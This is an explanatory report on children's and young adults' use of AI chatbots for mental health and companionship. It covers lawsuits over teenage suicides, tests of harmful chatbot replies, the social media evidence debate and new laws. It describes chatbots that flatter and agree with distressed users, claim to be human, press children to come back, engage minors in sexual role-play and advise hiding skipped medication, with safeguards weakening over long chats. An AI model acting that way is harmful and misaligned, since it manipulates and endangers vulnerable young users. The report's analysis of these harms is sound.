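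The same privacy worries clinicians. According to Popular Science, 63% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice in McBain's survey had told nobody they did so. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, urged adults to start conversations about it. Otherwise, no adult will know if the advice is bad. But without chatbots, some of these young people might have told nobody about their problem at all.

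The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. The Jed Foundation reports that 65% of these users turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used it. For them, the fair comparison is between using a chatbot and having no support.

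Professional care is also scarce. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a summary for clinicians, says that AI could broaden access to mental health support but could also do harm. In *Mental health chatbots for kids?*, Powell (2026) reports a survey in which 76% of parents were less than comfortable with children using these chatbots, despite a shortage of therapists.

There is some evidence that a chatbot built for treatment can work. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further among those who used it. But clinicians helped develop Therabot, and staff monitored its messages. In the Surgo survey, 69% of the young people who used AI for their mental health used tools not designed for that purpose.

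Shy teenagers can also use a chatbot to practise. In the Common Sense survey, 40% of children who used AI had rehearsed conversations or social skills with it. The figure was 46% among those who felt lonely at least sometimes and 36% among the rest. Among those who found it harder to make friends, it was 47%. A girl who wants to ask a classmate to the cinema can try three ways of asking without being laughed at. No one knows whether rehearsing leads to more friends, and a sycophantic chatbot could be poor practice because real classmates are less approving.

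*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a study that surveyed students three times. Those who felt more socially supported at the second survey were slightly less lonely at the third, and those who were more anxious about social interaction were slightly lonelier. The researchers also suggest that students use AI to work out what is wrong and prepare what to say, then ask a person for help, but they had not tested whether this works.

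A chatbot used in this way would be a bridge to human care. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* distinguishes this role from two others, a tool and a substitute for care. The English survey gives some reason to think that students do not usually use chatbots as a substitute. Of the 662 students who had used chatbots for mental health support, 92.1% had also had other help within the year, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care services.

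That survey can't show that a chatbot led anyone to a counsellor, because students may have seen the counsellor first. The combination also didn't meet everyone's needs, since 63.2% of the chatbot users still wanted more support. The other 7.9%, about 52 students, reported no help from anyone except a chatbot. If a chatbot gave one of them dangerous advice, there may have been nobody else to contradict it.

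## Deaths, lawsuits and tests of harmful replies

Several families say a chatbot gave their child dangerous replies while no adult knew about the conversation, and that the child then died by suicide. In his speech Harry cited a lawsuit over teenagers' deaths, but Tanno does not name it. The best-known suit over a companion chatbot concerned one boy and had settled eight months earlier. A group of suits against OpenAI in San Francisco fits better, because it covers the deaths of at least two teenagers, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey. Florida had also sued OpenAI in June. Harry may have meant any of these, or the litigation in general.

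### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men and licensed the company's technology. (Daniel De Freitas is not the De Freitas who studied chatbots' farewells.)

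The suit alleged that a chatbot had drawn Sewell into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. Garcia's lawyers argued that the product was mainly for sexual role-play but posed as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. They also said Character.AI had few or no ways to protect him or alert an adult, as LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports.

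The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If she had treated it as protected, other families would have found it much harder to sue over a chatbot's replies. A judge ruling on a request to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so she did not rule on why Sewell died.

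In January 2026 the two companies agreed "in principle" to settle this and other suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Court documents showed settlements in four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but the terms were not immediately available, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). That period ended in April, so the case is over unless someone reopened it. No jury heard the evidence, and companies also settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, so the settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death.

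### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for homework and questions about his driving test, then started to write about his mental health, according to Fortune (2025). He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

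The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It also says OpenAI already had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide are less damning than they look, because it writes far more than a teenager does and a reply urging someone to ring a suicide helpline also counts as a mention. The 377 flags are harder for OpenAI to explain, because they suggest its systems repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued.

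In its court response in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal (2025). According to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's lawyers also say he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family disputes this account and accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, The Decoder reports.

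Both sides' figures could be right. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer. OpenAI says the family quoted only selected parts of the chats. It has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check which account the conversations support.

In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with eleven other suits. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all twelve until a judge took charge of the combined proceeding. Grouping lets the courts decide shared legal questions once, but it can delay a family that sued early. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. On 1 December 2026 the families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

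### Later suits

Most of the twelve grouped suits concern adults, and some were brought by living users who say ChatGPT damaged their mental health. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe the product in terms close to Harry's. When they asked to have the cases grouped, they alleged that OpenAI had fostered dependency through stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, encouragement to keep talking and round-the-clock availability.

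One of the twelve comes from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause or dismiss that suit just because it overlapped with the state case, according to Courthouse News. The judge decided only which courts may hear the claims, not whether ChatGPT had any part in the deaths.

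In October 2026 the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his son's death. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was bound to suffer. They add that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If this is accurate, OpenAI can't point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts, as it does in Raine. But teenagers sometimes hide their distress well, and so far the public has heard mainly the family's side.

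Eight states sued OpenAI in the same week, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded promises of safety, especially to parents. They also cite flattery and imitated emotion as ways of building dependency. A state that sues over misleading promises may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which could make these suits easier to win than Raine but less informative about the deaths.

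### How a conversation goes wrong

A typical failure begins when a user tells the chatbot that they are in distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to Denver7. The company had claimed 700 million weekly users that August, so the estimate implies just over a million people a week. It covers all ages, depends on what OpenAI's software detects, and does not measure how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed.

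The software then has to detect the danger. Companies use classifiers, programs that score a message for signs of risk and trigger a protection when the score passes a threshold. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag more harmless text, such as song lyrics and essays about *Romeo and Juliet*.

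Even a chatbot that recognises distress can make it worse by agreeing too readily. It is kind to tell a boy that his week sounds awful, but agreeing that nobody cares about him supports a belief that is probably false and possibly dangerous. *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, argues that a chatbot's flattery and role-play can combine with a user's own biases. When the chatbot agrees with the boy, he becomes more certain and writes something bleaker, and the next reply tends to agree with that too because the model computes each reply from the whole conversation. The paper suggests that people with existing mental health conditions may be more at risk, particularly if they are isolated or have trouble testing their beliefs against reality.

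Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A likely reason is that a long conversation contains hundreds of examples of how the chatbot talks to the user, while the safety instructions remain a few lines long.

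The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, saw something similar when it tested companion chatbots. In *No license required* (2026), it reports that the characters at first discouraged its test user from abruptly stopping medication. Two later supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision, and one encouraged the user to ignore a doctor's advice. Two characters are too few to show how often this happens, but a test that stopped after the first reply would have missed both failures.

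Long conversations would be riskier than short ones even if safeguards never weakened. If each reply to a distressed teenager had an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 200 replies were all safe would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real replies aren't independent, since a conversation that has gone wrong once is more likely to go wrong again. Still, a chatbot that does well on single questions can fail many of the people who talk to it every night. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for testing how a conversation develops for this reason, and notes that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. OpenAI said in 2026 that it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It says it has also introduced short safety summaries, which carry warning signs from earlier exchanges into later ones.

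Often no one outside the company finds out about a user's dangerous conversations with a chatbot. Garcia's lawyers made this complaint about Character.AI, and plaintiffs suing over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, make it about ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team wanted to report a user's violent conversations to the authorities, but officials responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI disputes this account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

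Alerting someone is hard to do accurately because most users are not in danger. By OpenAI's estimate, about 150 of every 100,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a week. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 135 correct alerts and about 999 false ones, or roughly seven false alarms for each real one. Many parents would gladly accept that ratio, but a teenager who expects an alarm may stop confiding in the chatbot and might not confide in anyone else. An alert is easier to justify when a user has 377 flagged messages, since repeated flags are much stronger evidence than one. OpenAI now sends some alerts to parents who have set up its parental controls.

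### A harmful reply every five minutes

At the October 2025 gala, Harry cited a test in which ParentsTogether staff encountered a harmful interaction on Character.AI every five minutes. ParentsTogether Action's report on the test, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), describes about 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters. Adult researchers created accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Character.AI did not accept users under 13, so 12-year-old "Olivia" used an account for a 13-year-old, but she told every character her real age.

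The researchers picked ten popular characters to suit each child's interests and talked to each character for 15 minutes. They dropped the characters that gave repetitive or perfunctory replies and talked to the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes or more. Altogether they counted 669 harmful interactions.

| Category | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
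| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

The second category is the most relevant to attachment. Characters claimed to be human, said they felt abandoned when the child was away and demanded more of the child's time. When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back, and the researchers felt somewhat compelled to continue.

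ParentsTogether defined a harmful interaction as a single reply "which contained harmful content". The researchers used their own judgement to decide what was harmful. Their examples range from a character that called a child weak and pathetic to one that explained to a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she wasn't taking her antidepressants. Because each reply counts separately, one long scene in which an adult character flirts with a 14-year-old could add dozens of interactions to the total of 669.

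The five-minute figure is also not an estimate of what an average child will encounter. The researchers raised sensitive topics in some conversations, though in others the character did so first. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who supported the work, wrote that the researchers had "hardly needed to search for" the harms. The test does show that in 2025, accounts registered to children could get sexual and manipulative replies from popular characters, months after Character.AI had announced new protections for teenagers.

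At the gala, Harry called the chatbots the companies' own and said, "This wasn't content created by a third party," in remarks that Associated Press quotes straight after describing the test. On Character.AI that is only partly true, because the company's model writes the replies but any user can create a character and its personality. The company still decides which characters a 13-year-old can reach. A character that ParentsTogether created became available as soon as the group published it, apparently without a safety review.

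Common Sense Media also tested Character.AI and repeatedly obtained dangerous advice, including explicit instructions for harmful activities. The chatbots had some benefits, but the group found no experience with them that was exclusively beneficial.

### Clinicians' tests

Few of the 669 replies concerned a child in a suicidal crisis, a situation that OpenAI's tests from October 2025 address more directly. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that replies falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common, depending on the subject. In its test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Clinicians who reviewed difficult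 cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than with GPT-4o, Denver7 reports.

This is better evidence about crisis replies than the ParentsTogether count, because clinicians compared two models against written standards. But OpenAI chose the cases, wrote the standards and published the results. It also acknowledged that the experts agreed only 71–77% of the time, so scores depend partly on who does the marking. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use, but it does show that the updated model could still give an unacceptable answer to someone who was suicidal. The results cover ChatGPT in general and don't show how well it handles a 14-year-old.

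There is still little research on harmful replies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found nine articles that recognised the risk of harmful or inappropriate replies. Only three of those articles covered studies in which chatbots had produced harmful replies, such as verbal abuse or encouragement of self-harm, sometimes unprompted.

### From a failure to a cause

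A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, but it can't show on its own that the person would have lived if the reply had been different. ChatGPT has so many users that some people who die by suicide will have talked to it shortly beforehand, whether or not it influenced them. Conversations that kept someone alive don't lead to lawsuits and rarely make the news.

Chung et al. (2026) show how news coverage distorts the public record of harm linked to chatbots. They analysed 71 news articles describing 36 mental health crises, a total given in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*. Suicide accounted for more than half of the cases whose severity was clear, and reports about minors were more likely to involve a death. Writing for Stuff (2026), the researchers warn that these numbers reflect what the media report, not how often such crises happen. Newspapers are unlikely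 to cover milder harm, such as a girl sleeping badly for a month because she stayed up talking to a chatbot.

Medical records avoid some of this distortion because they include patients whose cases never reach the news. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of patients' records that found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders. But the records contain only what patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down, and these patients were already ill.

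On 2 October 2026, the news site Futurism published *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026), with a headline stating that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". The article covers a paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, apparently *Tool or Companion?*, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. Drawing on existing research, they link emotional relationships with chatbots to "addiction-like attachment", worse symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm, but also to possible benefits such as a short-term reduction in loneliness. They argue that simulated empathy and excessive validation may gradually change how people see themselves and others, much as Harry fears. However, they separate the mechanisms that have direct evidence from those that have yet to be tested. The headline omits this distinction, which makes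 the evidence sound stronger than it is.

A court can decide a single case without settling the general question. In California, a defendant can be liable if its product was a substantial factor in a death, even when other things contributed, so Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts wouldn't automatically clear OpenAI. They might even count against the company if his family can show that a product used by so many troubled teenagers should have been safe for one who said he was suicidal.

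## How the harm compares with that of social media

Researchers have studied social media and young people for two decades and still disagree about how much harm it does, which makes it hard to use as a measure of the danger from chatbots. Chatbots could be more dangerous than social media and still be fairly safe if social media does teenagers very little harm, but the comparison is alarming if social media drove up teenage depression across the Western world.

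### The case against social media

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known critic of social media's effects on young people. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the platforms are unsafe for the teenagers who use them today. They also argue that the spread of social media in the early 2010s helped cause the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that soon followed in many Western countries. The historical claim is harder to prove, because an experiment run now can't show what started a trend more than a decade ago.

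Some of social media's harms are direct, such as bullying, blackmail over sexual images and contact with drug dealers. As far as Haidt and Rausch know, no researcher disputes that millions of adolescents experience these harms every year. Arturo Béjar, who later became a whistleblower, led a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users while working for the company. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

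The argument is mostly about depression and anxiety. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. A 2022 review found that the odds of depression rose by 13% with each extra daily hour. If the odds rise by the same proportion every hour, five hours would multiply them by 1.13⁵, or about 1.84. So if 10% of non-users were depressed, about 17% of five-hour users would be.

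Five hours is close to the average for American teenagers, by Haidt and Rausch's count. But such totals count time spent on guitar lessons the same as time spent looking at strangers' bodies in holiday photos. About two of the five hours go on YouTube, and in Haidt and Rausch's survey of Americans aged 18 to 27, only 15% wished YouTube had never existed, compared with 47% for TikTok.

### The same figures, read differently

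Candice Odgers, a psychologist, has argued in *Nature* that the link runs the other way, because teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more than their healthy classmates, or use it differently. The same selection effect complicates the chatbot surveys. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites don't support her. They point to a large American study that followed children over time, in which increases in social media use predicted later depression. Another team, using the same data, found that earlier depression and anxiety did not predict later use.

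Some studies find effects in both directions. Knowing which came first also doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a divorce at home.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists at Cambridge and Oxford, have questioned the size of the link. Their 2019 analysis of three large datasets found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in adolescents' wellbeing, a figure that *Connected but at Risk* cites as evidence of trivially small average effects. Haidt and Rausch object that such analyses mix social media with other screens, girls with boys, and depression with vaguer kinds of unhappiness. They give the example of a review of 226 studies in which the correlation between social media use and overall wellbeing was 0.01, but the correlations with depression and anxiety were 0.13 and 0.18. (A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.)

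*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent review. It covers 153 studies that followed children and teenagers aged 2 to 19, some for up to two decades, according to James Cook University's *Study links youth digital media use to later risks*. HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child adolescent mental health and development* (2026) reports correlations of between 0.09 and 0.21 between social media use and depression, behavioural problems, thoughts of self-harm and substance use.

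If social media use had no link to depression, 50% of the heavier-using half of teenagers would be in the more depressed half. With correlations of 0.09 to 0.21, between 53% and 57% would be, if both measures follow a bell curve. Knowing only how long her daughter spends on Instagram therefore tells a mother very little about the girl's mood. But if social media causes even part of the link, there could be many extra cases of depression across a whole country.

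Teague's team called the risk comparable to that from physical inactivity or an unhealthy diet, according to *Social Media Poses Risks to Children's Mental Health, Review Concludes* (Thompson, 2026). An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) concluded from the same results that screen media have "little predictive role" in young people's mental health, and said that weaknesses in the research had probably inflated even these weak links.

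A 2025 review, *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.22. Their results varied so much that, by the review's figures, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.45.

Official bodies have reached opposite conclusions too. The US Surgeon General called for policies that further limit children's access to social media. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared these two reports with the American Psychological Association's advice and found that the three shared less than 1% of their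 sources, although they used broadly similar kinds of research.

Researchers disagree partly about which mistake would be worse. Haidt and Rausch think a false alarm would do little harm, because children would only have to wait a few years for an account, whereas false reassurance could leave millions ill or abused. Przybylski and his colleagues think false alarms do more harm than that. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which social media improved the wellbeing of LGBTQ people and helped Black teenagers develop a positive identity. A gay boy in a small town may therefore lose more than his classmates by waiting for an account.

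### When people quit

Experiments in which people give up social media avoid the selection effect. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 32 such trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting back reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The average person who cut back was therefore less depressed than about 58% of those who didn't, and less anxious than about 61%. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

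The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average improvement of only 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, and breaks of more than a week made them feel better, by 0.156. Haidt and Rausch liken the bad first days to withdrawal. That is plausible, but splitting a dataset after seeing a disappointing average can also produce patterns by chance.

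In a 2020 Meta experiment called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work and dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative". The company had an obvious interest in dismissing them, but its objection has some merit, because people who have read that Facebook makes them miserable may expect to feel better without it.

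The trials could also understate the benefit of everyone quitting together. Someone who quits Instagram on their own still has friends who arrange their weekends there. In a study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, American students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But the average student was willing to pay to give them up if most other students on campus did too.

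Economists have captured some of this group effect by comparing places that got fast internet earlier or later. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States all found that mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young people. But it also brought games, pornography and online shopping. A study of Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006 isolates the effect of social media better. It found more symptoms of mental illness soon after Facebook reached a campus.

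This evidence makes it hard to believe that the whole link is a selection effect. There is less evidence for schoolchildren, though, because many participants in this research were adults. Orben is helping to lead a trial of reduced social media use in Bradford, England.

### The states against Meta

A coalition of American states sued Meta in 2023, and on 18 August 2026 four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began a trial before a jury in Oakland. The states alleged that Meta had deceived the public about the risks of Facebook and Instagram, built features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

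The features included infinite scroll, photo filters, the "like" button and the ranking algorithms, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Béjar testified that autoplay, like counters and infinite scroll were "inherently unsafe for teenagers". He said Meta's safety features were designed to fail because teenagers had to switch them on, which he compared to turning on an air bag at the start of every drive (NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)).

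Meta denied the allegations. Its lawyer told the jury that the states were misrepresenting its policies and quoting internal documents selectively, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. The states sought up to $1.4 trillion, according to the same outlet, or around $200 billion, according to DW.

The two sides settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, and the agreement covers nearly every state. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

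- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it
- no notifications by default overnight or during school hours
- no display of like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Meta must also accept an independent auditor and do more to detect users' ages. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years according to California, or about $18 billion according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Roughly $5.3 billion of this depends on Google and TikTok adopting similar time limits, night blocks and age checks, and paying similar amounts. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Newsday (2026), so even the full $18 billion would average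 less than 1% of that revenue per year over the ten years.

California's announcement does not mention any admission of fault, and Meta (2026) presented the agreement as "building on our longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. The jury never decided whether the states were right. Even a verdict would have left the scientific question open. The case was going to center on deception, according to Stanford Law School's *What's at Stake in the Meta Trial*, so jurors could have found that Meta hid what it knew without deciding how much depression Instagram causes. The settlement does establish duties that a court can enforce.

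An earlier case against social media companies, brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., did reach a jury. The companies blamed her for opening accounts before she was 13 and blamed her parents for her addiction and depression. The jury "did not respond well", according to *The Case Against Social Media*, published on Haidt's site After Babel. Prince Harry's complaint that companies blame parents and children accurately describes that defence. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts are ongoing.

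### An old alarm or a new kind of machine

Earlier technologies prompted warnings like Harry's. Mansfield and colleagues, sceptics who include Przybylski, list successive waves of worry about television, video games, online games, social media and smartphones. They argue that researchers keep blaming a single technology for trends with many causes, and that governments then act on weak evidence. From 2011 to 2021 South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as the night block in the Meta settlement. Research suggested that the law had no effect.

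A history of false alarms is a good reason to want evidence before believing the next warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. Researchers also still disagree about whether the alarm over social media was false, so it is odd to include it in that history. Haidt and Rausch say that headlines drove the comic-book scares of the 1950s, whereas parents today see their own children's sleep and mood change after the children get a phone. That argument is weaker for chatbots, because many parents don't know that their children are talking to one.

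The better reply is that a chatbot responds to what its user says, such as a boy telling it that nobody likes him, which a television programme cannot do. The sceptics largely accept that this is new. Mansfield and colleagues expect human-like AI to have a wider range of benefits and harms than social media and games have had, with effects that depend more on circumstances. They also note that young people in Britain have taken up generative AI faster than they took up social media.

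If chatbots are different in kind from social media, findings about social media, whether reassuring or worrying, don't automatically apply to them. We also can't infer from the difference whether chatbots help or harm, because a program that can respond to a boy's worst thoughts can make them worse or talk him out of them.

### Feeds and chatbots side by side

| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
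| Young users | Nearly all teenagers in countries such as the US | 64% of Americans aged 13–17 for any purpose; just over one in ten US students for companionship |
| Time spent | Nearly five hours a day for the average US teenager, including YouTube | Nearly a third of US teenagers use one daily |
| Main routes to harm | Comparison with others, bullying, predatory strangers, lost sleep | Flattery, dangerous advice, sexual role-play, less time with people |
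| Worst documented outcomes | Sexual exploitation and blackmail; deaths that families blame on what happened online | Dangerous replies to vulnerable users; deaths that families blame on chatbots |
| Evidence about causes | Dozens of randomised experiments, mostly short and many with adults; natural experiments | A few randomised trials, with adults |
| Visibility to parents | Partial: friends and followers see posts, but messages are private | Low: usually nobody else sees the conversation |

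The row on time is the least satisfactory, because a girl counted as a daily ChatGPT user might spend two minutes on a maths problem or three hours talking about her break-up.

Social media and chatbots also overlap. On Snapchat or Instagram, a boy can see photographs of a party he wasn't invited to and then tell a chatbot in the same app how he feels about it. A survey that asks how long he spends on Snapchat will count both activities as social media use. If he feels worse that night, it will be hard to tell whether the photographs or the chatbot was responsible. A company that runs both could also use what he tells the chatbot to choose his next posts, or use his viewing habits to shape the chatbot's replies. Comparing the two as separate products would then make little sense.

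### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

Harry's supporters could mean that chatbots harm the average young user more than social media does, but the evidence doesn't allow a ranking. Social media's average effect appears to be small and negative. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, but in other experiments talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness. A fair test would randomly assign teenagers to give up social media, chatbots, both or neither, and measure the same outcomes in every group. It would also have to record how much time they had spent on each, because chatbots could do more harm per minute but less per user if teenagers spend less time on them.

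The warning could instead mean that chatbots are worse for a vulnerable minority, which is its most plausible reading. A social media feed can show a suicidal boy something terrible, but a chatbot can agree with him in detail, every night for months, without anyone else knowing. Other children are in danger from people, such as classmates who torment them or a stranger who blackmails them over a photograph. Talking to a chatbot doesn't create that kind of danger, and these children might even ask one what to do. The lawsuits show that there are terrible cases involving both technologies, but nobody knows what share of vulnerable users either one harms.

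The last possibility is that chatbots do more harm in total. That is very unlikely at present because so many teenagers spend so long on social media. If nearly all American teenagers use social media and one in ten uses a chatbot for companionship, companion use would have to do about ten times as much harm per user to match social media's total. Counting the 64% who use chatbots for anything, including homework, lowers the multiple to about 1.6, and it will shrink further as more teenagers start using chatbots.

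## What laws, companies and parents can do

Lawmakers can require companies to prepare for suicidal users without knowing whether chatbots are worse than social media, and California already does. California and New York have since passed laws that go much further, restricting how affectionate a chatbot can be with a child. Harry called "bans, settlements and payouts" incomplete remedies, and these laws come closer to the design changes he and Meghan want. But most of the new rules have yet to take effect, so the evidence about them comes mainly from experiments on flattery, memory and reminders, not from children using chatbots under the rules.

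### What is in force and what is proposed

| Place | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243: AI notices, a protocol for suicidal users, extra rules for known minors | In force |
| California | SB 1119: age checks, time limits, limits on manipulation, parental controls | Law since September 2026, but most duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| New York | S9051B: ban on offering minors 12 kinds of chatbot feature | Law since October 2026, but starts on 1 January 2027 |
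| US Congress | Several bills on children and chatbots | Proposed |
| Australia | Codes on sexual, violent and self-harm material | In force since March 2026 |

The US House of Representatives passed a package of online child safety measures in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators dismissed the package as "toothless". A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, which cover chatbots and addictive design.

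Two more Senate bills directly address children's attachment to chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The other would ban chatbots from interacting romantically with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

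The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That could cover a manipulative companion chatbot, but a regulator would have to show the harm. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is aimed mainly at search engines and services where users share content with one another, and a private chat with a program isn't much like either.

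### Reminders and crisis protocols

SB 243 applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and video game characters that can only discuss the game. The law defines chatbots by what they can do, so it can cover general-purpose assistants. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an official analysis of the later bill, names ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

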